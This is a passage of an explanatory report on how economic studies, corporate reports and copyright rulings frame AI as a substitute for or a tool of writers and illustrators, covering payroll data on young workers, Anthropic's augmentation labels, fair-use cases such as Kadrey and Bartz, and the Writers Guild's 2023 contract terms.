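Upwork also reported that freelancers' earnings from AI jobs had grown by 25 per cent in a year. That total covers only one kind of work, so it doesn't show whether copywriters' earnings grew or collapsed. Kelly Monahan, who runs Upwork's research institute, told Axios that the higher earnings typically went to people with experience in their field, including graphic designers who used image generators. That group would not include designers who no longer got any work.

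The length of a study also affects how much benefit researchers find. The artists in Zhou and Lee's study gained most in their first two months with AI, so researchers who had stopped measuring then would have reported a larger benefit.

### Exposure scores and "jobs at risk"

Exposure scores measure only how much of the work AI could do or speed up, but people often report them as numbers of jobs at risk. The headline depends heavily on the threshold a researcher chooses. According to *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), 94 per cent of British jobs had some exposure to LLMs in 2023/24, 13 per cent had high exposure (a score above 0.5), and none were fully exposed. A journalist could use the same scores to write that AI affects almost every job or that it can take over none of them, but neither statement would be a forecast of how many people will lose work.

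The word "exposure" also has several meanings. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, combines two of them in a report on the labour market. One is Eloundou and colleagues' theoretical measure, by which, Anthropic notes, LLMs could speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations. The other is "observed exposure", the share of tasks that people already do with Claude at work, which is much lower. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) uses the word for an occupation's share of all Claude queries. An occupation can score high on this measure because many people work in it or because they took up chatbots early.

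Microsoft researchers who studied 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot warned against equating what AI can do with automation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Exposure scores are still useful for sorting occupations into groups before measuring what happened to the workers in them, a use that doesn't treat the scores as predictions.

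### When a chat counts as "augmentation"

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tries to separate help from replacement. Claude sorts a sample of conversations into five patterns or "none of the above". Two patterns count as automation. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over a whole task ("translate this document"), and in a *feedback loop*, the user asks for a result and then for changes ("edit this email", then "make it more casual"). The other three count as augmentation: *task iteration*, in which the user and Claude refine something together; *learning*; and *validation*, in which Claude checks the user's work.

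In November 2025, augmentation made up just over half of conversations on Claude's website and app, according to Anthropic. Traffic from companies that had built Claude into their own software was mostly automated. By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly in the app, and automation had fallen sharply in the software traffic but was still far more common there than augmentation (Anthropic, 2026, March edition).

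The June edition gives no separate split for writing or design, but it describes how people produce particular kinds of text. Anthropic (2026) found that 81 per cent of conversations that produced a blog post or article were for work. The median such conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, and many of those long exchanges would probably count as augmentation. In Claude Code, where Claude works for longer without supervision, the median session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt.

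A long, collaborative chat can still replace a hired writer, because the labels describe how the user works with Claude, not whom the user would otherwise have paid. Suppose a company used to pay a copywriter £150 for each blog post. The table shows four invented conversations.

| Who uses Claude | What happens | Likely label | Copywriter's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriter | Tells Claude to cut her finished post to 500 words | Automation | £150 |
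| Copywriter | Asks Claude to check her draft for errors | Augmentation | £150 |
| Marketing manager | Orders a post with one prompt | Automation | £0 |
| Marketing manager | Refines a post with Claude over 13 rounds | Augmentation | £0 |

The label is based on the type of conversation and doesn't show who is typing, which is what the copywriter's income depends on. If the manager switched from the chat to Claude Code, the index would probably record a move from augmentation to automation, even though the copywriter had already lost the work.

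The index's occupation data cannot correct for this, because the index assigns each conversation to the occupation that usually does the task. When a marketing manager edits an article with Claude, the conversation counts towards the figures for editors. Anthropic found that conversations about better-paid work involved more effort from both the user and Claude, and suggested that this looked more like augmentation than displacement. But the person making the effort may not be someone who used to earn a living from that work.

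Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users suggests that such cases are common. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 per cent of sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for other work. They may previously have done some of this work themselves and given some to staff or contractors. More directly, 27 per cent of all respondents reported saving money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. Anthropic does not say how many of those services were writing or design, and its users are not a representative sample.

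The "automation" label is no better as a sign of harm to the user. In the same survey, people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This may be because enthusiasts delegate more, but it would also make sense if many of these users were delegating chores while keeping their clients.

The labels "augmentation" and "automation" can change meaning when other researchers borrow them. Anthropic defines augmentation as AI collaborating with a user on a task. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns define it as a change that makes work more efficient without replacing human labour, and automation as a change that directly replaces that labour. They still use Anthropic's conversations to measure both, so they treat descriptions of chats as evidence about jobs. Upwork likewise told Axios that workers using AI for augmentation outnumbered those using it for automation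 by more than two to one, and Axios compared this pattern with Anthropic's. Even if that ratio is right, it describes people who have work and leaves out clients who stopped hiring.

### Young employees and whole industries

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most prominent study to build this split into its variables, analyzed ADP payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score and found no widespread loss of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as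 in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The choice of measure also affects how quickly the problem seems to have grown. The first version of the study gave a headline figure of 13 per cent, adjusted for changes at each firm. The Decoder described this as a drop in young workers' employment, but it was a fall relative to less exposed work. The newer figure of 19 per cent is unadjusted, and the equivalent figure for July 2025 is 15 per cent. The gap therefore widened by four points in a year, rather than the six suggested by comparing 13 with 19 per cent.

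Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's labels to separate replacement from help. For each occupation, they measured how much of the related Claude use was automation, how much was augmentation, and how much use there was overall. They then estimated how each measure related to employment, holding the other two constant. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less where the automation measure was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher. Augmentation had no clear relationship with employment for these workers, but it was associated with about 2 points more growth for those aged 41 to 49.

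The 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported that entry-level employment had declined where AI automates work but not where AI most augments it. In the 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues refer to augmentation as "complementary usage", partly because "labour-augmenting" has a different technical meaning in the theory of economic growth. The new term arguably implies more than the old one, because nobody can tell from a chat whether AI raises demand for anyone's labour.

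Occupations with the lowest augmentation scores hardly appear in Claude's data, so comparing low and high scores partly means comparing jobs where people do not use AI with jobs where they do. The results were similar when the researchers dropped occupations with little use, and the pattern among young workers also held in later samples of conversations. This is good evidence that the labels reflect something real about occupations, even though they cannot show who replaced whom.

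For writers and illustrators, the bigger limitation is that the data cover full-time employees, mostly at larger firms. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a dashboard that updates the ADP results monthly, which will make them easier to follow but will not add freelancers to the data.

Makridis reached a more cheerful conclusion by studying whole industries. In an article for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, he describes how he and Johnston used official records covering over 95 per cent of US employers from 2017 to 2024. They compared industries across states by how exposed their pre-pandemic mix of occupations was to AI. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers from Oklahoma's. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 10 per cent higher by 2024, employment 3.9 per cent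 and the total wage bill 4.8 per cent.

Workers received only about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Output rose by 10 per cent and the wage bill by 4.8 per cent. Because wages make up about 60 per cent of output in these industries, the rise in the wage bill equals about 2.9 per cent of output. Researchers would call this a success for labour if they counted jobs, but a loss if they measured labour's share of output.

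Makridis and Johnston also divide exposure into two kinds. Employment rose by about 4 per cent where AI raises productivity but still needs human judgement. Where AI can work independently, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly. The first kind, "augmentative exposure", differs from Anthropic's augmentation because it depends on what the task requires, not on how people chat with AI. It is also partly circular, because a category defined by AI's inability to replace people is unlikely to show much replacement. The result is still informative, because employment could have fallen if people who worked faster needed fewer colleagues. But a task that needs human judgement does not necessarily need the judgement of the person who used to do it, as the marketing manager's 13 rounds with Claude illustrate.

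Industry totals also don't show moves between occupations. Makridis attributes part of the growth to new firms and to workers who change roles, and employment rose mainly in states where people changed jobs often. If a publisher lost three illustrators and hired three data analysts, the industry's employment would be unchanged. The timing also raises doubt, because the gains began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Makridis credits earlier business tools, such as the marketing-copy generator Jasper. These may have helped, but industries with many office workers could also have grown faster after the pandemic for other reasons.

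### Adobe's case for "redistribution"

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on these choices. Adobe, which sells design software and AI tools, reports evidence of "redistribution rather than replacement". Its main figure is an 8 per cent rise in US job postings for creative professionals, from roughly 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026.

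The two numbers come from different sources. For September, Adobe used about 28,000 postings that mentioned creative software, collected from the job site Indeed and two portfolio sites, Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policy, so for April Adobe used about 25,000 postings from the data company Revelio Labs. Adobe discloses the switch in its method note but not beside the headline figure. If Revelio's collection captured 8 per cent more of the existing creative postings than the earlier sources did, there was no growth. The true change could also have been larger than 8 per cent.

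Focusing on total postings instead of shares would have reversed Adobe's headline. The total in its data fell by 11 per cent, from 28,000 to 25,000, while the share for dedicated creative roles rose from about 38 to 45 per cent. Adobe concludes that creative work is moving back from general business roles to specialists. A pessimist could have cited the fall in the total as evidence that demand for creative skills was shrinking. Neither conclusion is safe, because the change of source affects both the total and the shares.

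Even with a single source, the comparison would be weak. It covers two points seven months apart, both long after image generators appeared, and has no comparison group to show whether postings were rising generally. Adobe acknowledges that postings are not hires and that it has no multi-year trend. Its list of roles for which employers seek AI skills includes graphic designers, video editors and animators, but gives no separate figure for illustrators.

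The claim that work has shifted from production to selection and direction comes mainly from interviews and an Adobe survey of 1,433 people in the US and UK, conducted over four days in April 2026. More than half of the respondents (827) were "creators", a group that includes hobbyists. A single survey can show how people use AI now, but not that any part of their work has grown, and Adobe accepts that it did not measure how respondents divide their time. The survey also could not detect replacement well, because it asked people who still do creative work.

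Some of Adobe's own evidence fits the substitute framing. Several respondents were making fewer social media posts because clients now generated their own, and 46 per cent of US professionals thought it likely that AI threatened their profession. Adobe also estimates that about twelve million Americans are training for creative careers, roughly three times the number of current US creative professionals and students combined. Adobe presents this as wider access to creative work, but for an established illustrator it could mean much more competition for a few hundred extra postings.

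### Which disagreements survive?

Many apparent conflicts between studies disappear once we see that they measured different things, though some studies that measured the same thing still disagree. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Someone who counted layoffs at these companies would conclude that AI had done little harm, while a graduate looking for a first job there would disagree. Unemployment figures can mislead in the same way because, as *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out, a young person who is never hired into an occupation isn't counted as an unemployed member of it.

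Other findings appear to conflict because they cover groups of different sizes. In that study, workers under 30 held about a quarter of jobs, and their employment in exposed occupations fell by about 8 per cent. That alone would lower total employment by about 2 per cent, which is close to the estimate for workers of all ages. The small overall decline therefore reflects the larger decline among young workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the early evidence "mixed" because national studies found no clear effect while platform studies found losses in writing, but those results are compatible.

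Makridis and Brynjolfsson also conflict less than they seem to, because an industry can grow while its employers hire fewer young people into certain occupations. Both studies found better employment outcomes where they judged that AI helps people than where they judged that it replaces them. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) compares the two studies and notes that gains in the industry study were particularly strong among young workers. That finding is harder to reconcile with the payroll data, although the industry study ends in 2024 and the gap in the payroll data has widened since.

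Other disputes remain after researchers align their measures, and changing the framing won't settle which result is closer to the truth. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares ADP data with the American Community Survey, using the same age group, exposure score and years (2022 to 2024). In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed. In the survey, the gap was 2.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. The paper traces most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to revised population weights in the survey.

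The cause of the gap is also in dispute. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimated fall halved, from 18 to 9 per cent. The smaller figure is better if the pandemic harmed young graduates' prospects for reasons unrelated to AI, but the larger is better if AI replaces exactly the kind of knowledge that people learn at university. Remote work is another possible cause. Lambert and Schindler found that the apparent effect of AI became much weaker once they accounted for remote work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could and still found a decline. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), which reviews these and other conflicting results, concludes that both the size of the effect on junior workers and its cause are unresolved.

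No one has yet run such a test on the two studies of human-written ebooks. If someone measured launch revenue for the books whose ratings Reimers and Waldfogel counted, and the result still conflicted with Chakrabarty and colleagues' findings for the same genres, the remaining disagreement would be about facts.

### Can good data overrule a framing?

An economist might object that this overstates the influence of framing. Researchers choose their questions, but several have published results that fit poorly with their starting point or their employer's interests. Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, reported a steep fall in content-writing posts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues named their study after the canaries that warned miners of gas, yet the first of their six findings is that there has been no widespread displacement.

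Good data can also show that a disputed choice matters less than critics suppose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures of exposure, including one for image generation. With each one, young workers' employment fell by 10 to 13 per cent in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. This agreement is evidence against the suspicion that the original result came from a convenient choice of measure.

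The objection is right about outcomes that a study records. The Danish pay records could have shown that chatbot users earned much more or much less, and they ruled out both. But those records cover employees, so they could not have contradicted a claim about freelance illustrators. More records of the same kind, or more accurate ones, would still leave out freelancers.

A study can reduce the problem by recording outcomes that matter under more than one framing. Goldberg and Lam counted human-made images as well as all images together, so they could test separately whether AI expanded the market and whether it hurt human artists. They found that it did both, which a count of total sales or of human sales alone would have missed.

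## How does copyright law use the idea of AI as a substitute or a tool?

In US copyright law, the distinction between a substitute and a tool matters in two situations. When a company copies books or pictures to train a model, courts ask whether the copying harms the market for the originals. When someone makes a picture with AI and wants to copyright it, courts ask whether the person used the AI as a tool or left the creative choices to it. Neither question is the same as whether a writer or illustrator has lost work to AI.

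### Three kinds of market harm

AI companies that train on unlicensed works usually rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, a use is more likely to be fair if it is *transformative*, meaning it serves a new purpose. Companies therefore describe a model as a new kind of tool that learns from books, while creators rely on the fourth factor and describe the model as a rival.

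Two judges in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on AI training within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that using books to train Claude was fair use, but claims over pirated copies continued toward trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. A month earlier, a US Copyright Office report had concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

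Chhabria set out three ways training could harm the market for a book. The table shows how the two judges and the Copyright Office treated each.

| Kind of harm | Example | *Kadrey* | *Bartz* | Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that replace the work | A chatbot reproduces a novel for someone who would have bought it | Counts, but Llama could not do this | Would count, but the authors alleged no such copies | Counts |
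| Lost licence fees | A company trains on a novel without paying for permission | Does not count | Does not count | Counts where a licensing market exists or is likely |
| Market dilution | A reader buys a generated thriller instead of a human-written one | Counts, and may often decide the case | Does not count | Counts |

The first kind of harm is the least controversial. The claim of such harm failed in *Kadrey* because neither side's expert could make Llama reproduce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. An appeals court had earlier allowed Google to show scattered snippets that could add up to 16 per cent of a book.

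Counting the second kind of harm, lost licence fees, is circular. Anyone who copies without permission has failed to pay a fee, so if the missing fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the copyright owner in every case. Chhabria therefore thought it irrelevant whether a market for training licences existed. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights holders' group, argues in a brief against OpenAI that such markets are already robust and that their loss counts as harm. Existing deals show that licensing is practical, which weakens the companies' claim that they could not have asked for permission. But a company may buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit, so the deals do not show that the law requires one.

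### The dispute over dilution

Alsup rejected the third kind of harm, writing that the authors might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing books. Copyright has never protected a novelist from someone who reads her books, learns from them and writes a different book. Chhabria answered that a child who learns to write is nothing like a product that lets one person generate countless books.

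Meta and a group of law professors argued that a model's output should count as harm only if it infringes copyright itself. Chhabria disagreed. He reasoned that a generated romance substitutes for a human-written one when a reader buys it instead, even if the two books share no sentences. Courts had no reason to consider this in earlier cases, because a single similar work could do little damage to the original. The Copyright Office had reached a similar view, while acknowledging that the question was new. It was concerned about the speed and scale of AI output, including pictures that imitate an artist's style.

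The main objection to dilution is that it seems to give authors control over genres and styles, which copyright leaves free for everyone. Under Chhabria's narrower version, a company that copied protected books to build its model might have to pay for them, but nobody would have to withdraw a generated romance. A company whose model was trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could produce as many romances as it liked.

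Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which LLMs exist but did not learn from copyrighted books. Under that comparison, the legal harm is smaller than the total harm from AI. In an invented example, a novel would have sold 1,000 copies without LLMs and now sells 800. If LLMs had been trained only on older and licensed books, they might have competed less well, and the novel might have sold 850. The author has lost 200 sales to AI, but only 50 of them because of the unlicensed copying.

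The studies of ebooks and stock images described earlier come closer to estimating the 200 than the 50, because they compare markets with more and less AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, say their results bear directly on fair use, and one of their findings does address the effect of training. They looked for rare expressions that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large sample of the internet. Among successful books with substantial AI text, those that shared more of these expressions with existing books also earned more. The researchers did not find this pattern in human-written books. The difference suggests that what models learned from books helps their output compete, but it does not show how many sales a model without that training would have taken, or whether the expressions came from books still in copyright.

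### What the evidence has to show

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they had barely mentioned dilution. Meta's expert reported that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on sales of their books. The plaintiffs replied by citing a short passage about AI books "flooding Amazon" in an expert report. Chhabria wrote that they had "made the wrong arguments" and stressed that his ruling covered only these thirteen people.

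To find harm on that record, he would have had to make five assumptions: people could use Llama to make competing books, they would do so, readers would buy those books instead of human-written ones, the lost sales would include the plaintiffs' own books, and training on copyrighted works made Llama meaningfully better at making such books. Each assumption is plausible, but all five would have to be true. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be only about a third (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

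Meta's evidence was not strong either. It covered a short period after the release, and most of the plaintiffs were famous. Chhabria expected that AI would not affect the market for Agatha Christie's books but might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. On this theory, a little-known romance writer would make a better plaintiff. So would an illustrator, since Chhabria expected image generators to greatly affect the market for pictures.

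Lawyers in later cases have followed this suggestion. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed with other music publishers against Anthropic over the lyrics of 499 songs, argues all three kinds of harm. The publishers say that Claude reproduces their lyrics, that Anthropic undermined a market for training licences, and that "new" lyrics from Claude dilute the market for human ones. An earlier attempt to rely on licence fees failed in March 2025, when Judge Eumi Lee found no irreparable harm to a licensing market whose existence depended on the unsettled question of fair use (Brittain, 2025).

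Anthropic has answered the dilution argument by quoting Universal Music Group, whose companies are among the plaintiffs. According to Complete Music Update (2026), Anthropic's filing cites Universal telling investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. The statement is awkward for Universal, but it is weaker evidence about songwriters, because a loss too small to matter to Universal could still be most of an obscure lyricist's income. Companies also have reason to play down such risks to investors and emphasize them in court.

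Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). She seemed open to the idea that AI "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). The types matter because lyrics that Claude copies raise a different kind of harm from lyrics it invents. In November, a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs was dismissed, though the publishers may amend and refile it (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

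The largest pending case combines the suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. In September 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) counts 56 briefs from outsiders that Stein agreed to accept. The economist Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief for the plaintiffs, while Gans, the economist who doubted that anyone could define pro-worker AI, filed one for OpenAI. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the US government also filed a brief for OpenAI and that several briefs attack the market dilution argument. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It argued that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers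 probably was not.

Stein had not ruled by early November. New cases continue to arrive, and Harfield (2026) counts eight for November alone in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

### Why the ROSS ruling leaves the question open

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training decided against a company whose product did not generate text. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers that answered questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 practice questions and answers to train it, many based on headnotes (short summaries of the legal points in an opinion) from Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters.

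In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had copied 2,243 headnotes to build a product with much the same purpose as Westlaw. It priced its service in line with Westlaw's, ran advertisements comparing the two, and won over some of Westlaw's customers. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found the use "minimally transformative, at best", and that the fourth fair use factor, market effect, favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market.

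Writers and illustrators can take some encouragement from the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. ROSS never showed its customers a headnote, so the court counted competition from its product as harm even though the product's output contained none of the copied text. That fits poorly with Meta's argument that only infringing output can cause harm. The title of Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), published by the Copyright Alliance, makes rights holders' hopes plain.

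But ROSS built one product to replace another. A general chatbot can write a novel, a tax letter or a computer program, so a judge could easily find that its purpose differs from a novel's. The harm is also spread across thousands of authors instead of falling on one competitor. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The court's decision also does not bind courts in New York or California, where the main cases against AI companies are.

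The ruling could matter more for specialised tools. Chhabria suggested in a footnote that training a model to make works that compete with its training data would be less transformative than training a general one. An image generator sold as a cheaper alternative to stock illustration would resemble ROSS more than ChatGPT does. Because ROSS's advertisements counted against it, AI companies now have a legal as well as a commercial reason to describe their products as tools for creative people. Their descriptions are therefore poor evidence of how customers use the products.

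### Who owns a picture made with AI?

US copyright protects only what a person has created. In its January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Copyright Office distinguishes between using AI to assist human creativity and using it to replace that creativity. An illustrator who draws a picture and uses AI to remove a smudge keeps full copyright in the picture. If AI generates part of a picture and determines how it looks, copyright does not cover that part.

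The US Copyright Office concluded that, with the systems then available, prompts alone do not give the user enough control to be the author of the output. It gives the example of a prompt for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The user specified those details, but the generator determined the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added a human hand that the prompt did not mention. In the Office's view, revising a prompt repeatedly is like re-rolling dice, because the user gets more results to choose from without gaining more control over any of them.

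People can still copyright their selection and arrangement of generated material, the changes they make to it, and any work of their own that remains visible in the result. The artist Kris Kashtanova fed an ink drawing into an image generator and registered the result, but the registration covers only the parts of the drawing that a viewer can still see. For an earlier comic, *Zarya of the Dawn*, the U.S. Copyright Office protected Kashtanova's text and arrangement of the pages but not the individual pictures, which were made with Midjourney.

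In the leading court case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Stephen Thaler named his computer system as the sole author of a picture. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025 because an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later. The ruling doesn't settle how much a person must contribute when using AI, which is the more useful question for illustrators. Jason Allen, who says he used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture with Midjourney, sued in 2024 after the US Copyright Office refused to register it. Newer image generators that reliably carry out detailed corrections may strengthen such claims, and the Office accepted that its view of prompts could change with the technology.

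These rules give publishers and studios a reason to limit their use of AI. If a games company generates its main character with AI, a competitor may be able to copy the parts that no human designed. The company is safer if an artist draws the character and AI fills in grass and clouds. The same rules also give the company a reason not to reveal that it used AI. Applicants for registration have to disclose AI material that is more than trivial, and those who conceal it risk losing the registration. But a company that expects never to sue anyone may prefer to let competitors assume that it owns everything.

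How much copyright law helps illustrators depends on how long a picture stays valuable. Studios will pay for human authorship of a character they hope to sell for decades. A company that needs a picture for this week's newsletter does not care whether someone copies it next month, so copyright gives it no reason to hire an illustrator. The same applies to much copywriting. A studio could also generate a character with AI and pay an artist to redraw it in a few hours, which may secure some copyright protection but would eliminate most of the paid work.

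In this part of the law, whether AI counts as a "tool" depends on who made the creative choices, regardless of who used to be paid to make them. The term therefore doesn't mean augmentation in the economic sense. A marketing manager who generates a picture and then substantially repaints it has used AI as a tool and may own the changes, even though she did it to avoid paying an illustrator.

### Britain and the European Union

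Britain has no general fair use defence, and its exception for computer analysis of copyrighted works covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government consulted on four options: leaving the law unchanged, requiring licences in all cases, allowing AI companies to train freely, or allowing them to train unless the owner objects. It preferred the last, known as an *opt-out*. Most respondents who used the online portal wanted licences instead.

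After a long dispute in the House of Lords, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic impact of each policy option. Both appeared in March 2026, and the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Under the Act, it had to consider the effects on copyright owners and on people who develop or use AI, including individuals and small businesses. This covers an illustrator's licence income and a start-up's cost of obtaining training data. A copywriter who has signed away her rights and lost her clients belongs to neither group unless she uses AI herself, so an assessment could comply with the Act and still leave out her loss.

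British law may also have limited influence over companies that train their models elsewhere. During the trial of *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty, a stock-image company, dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that the image generator itself was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

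An EU copyright exception adopted in 2019 lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out in a suitable way, such as through a machine-readable notice on a website. The EU's AI Act requires companies offering general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training material. In a case brought by the German royalty society GEMA, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that the exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce.

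An opt-out gives an illustrator control over her pictures but little protection for her income. She may not be able to add a notice to copies on her clients' websites. Even if every company respected her choice, she would still compete with models trained on other people's pictures, and her refusal alone makes no noticeable difference to what a model can do.

### Rights holders and displaced workers

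The person who makes a work may not own its copyright. Employers generally own the copyright in what their staff write or draw, and many freelance contracts transfer it to the client. The table shows what four invented people might gain from a successful lawsuit over AI training.

| Person | Effect of AI on income | Owns works used in training? | Likely result of a victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous novelist | None | Yes | Damages or licence fees |
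| Freelance illustrator who kept her rights | Lost half her commissions | Yes | A fee for old pictures, but no new commissions |
| Staff copywriter | Lost her job | No, her employer does | Nothing, though her employer may be paid |
| Recent graduate | Cannot find a first commission | No | Nothing |

The person with no loss would probably receive the most money, and the two people with no rights would receive none. An author's heirs could also collect fees even though AI had displaced no one in the family.

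Anthropic agreed to the largest payment so far, $1.5 billion over books it had pirated, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). This came to about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books before legal fees, and publishers often shared the money with authors. The payment was for how Anthropic had obtained the books, and nobody had to show that they had lost a sale. Copywriters and most illustrators had no claim.

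Having to pay for training material would make AI more expensive, but probably not by enough to slow the replacement of human work much. The settlement equals 0.4 per cent of the $380 billion valuation of Anthropic cited in the music publishers' March 2026 motion. A company pays for training material once and can then generate any number of articles, so the cost per article is tiny. It would make almost no difference to a client choosing between a £150 commission and a chatbot. Chhabria expected AI companies that lost in court to pay for licences rather than stop developing AI.

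Copyright owners could have more effect by refusing licences than by selling them, if enough of them refused together. A large publisher or picture library might also demand terms that prevent a model from imitating its artists. But those companies would be negotiating for themselves, and they may prefer a fee to a restriction that protects freelancers they no longer need.

Copyright also differs from labour law in its purpose, which is to reward authors so that the public gets more books and pictures. Chhabria therefore worried about the incentive to create, not about anyone's livelihood. He even counted it slightly in Meta's favour that Llama would help people produce new expression. If readers end up with plenty of good books, a court could conclude that copyright has served its purpose even if many writers have had to find other work.

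Unions have nevertheless supported copyright plaintiffs. Hendrix lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and both Writers Guilds among the plaintiffs' supporters in the OpenAI case. Studios usually own the scripts that Guild members write for them, so if a studio licenses its scripts for AI training, a screenwriter's share of the money depends on her contract.

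## What do union contracts and public policy assume about AI and creative work?

Copyright payments go to the owners of existing works, so many writers and illustrators who lose out on new work don't receive them. Union contracts, platform rules and public spending can help some of these people directly. Each of these measures rests on an assumption about what AI does to creative work, and few have produced measurable results.

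### The Writers Guild's 2023 agreement

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for US film and television writers, won the best-known contract terms on AI after its 2023 strike. These terms are Article 72 of its agreement with the studios, and *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints that article in full. Article 72 assumes that AI could be a substitute or a tool, depending on who decides to use it.

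Paragraph A defines generative AI as software that learns patterns from data and produces content, a definition that excludes older tools such as those used for visual effects. Under Paragraph B, AI cannot be a "writer" because it is not a person. Its output therefore isn't "literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts for which writers receive pay and credit.

Paragraph C applies when a studio gives a writer an AI draft to work from. The studio must disclose that AI produced the draft. It can't treat the draft as existing material when setting the writer's pay, or as source material (such as a novel that a film adapts) when credit is decided. The draft also can't disqualify the writer from "separated rights", which are further rights that belong to whoever originates a story.

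In an example from the official text, published by the WGA (2023), a studio hands Writer A an AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The studio must pay A at least the minimum for a whole screenplay, plus a supplement for working without assigned material. If Writer B later revises A's version, the studio owes B only the minimum for a rewrite, and A's script counts towards credit.

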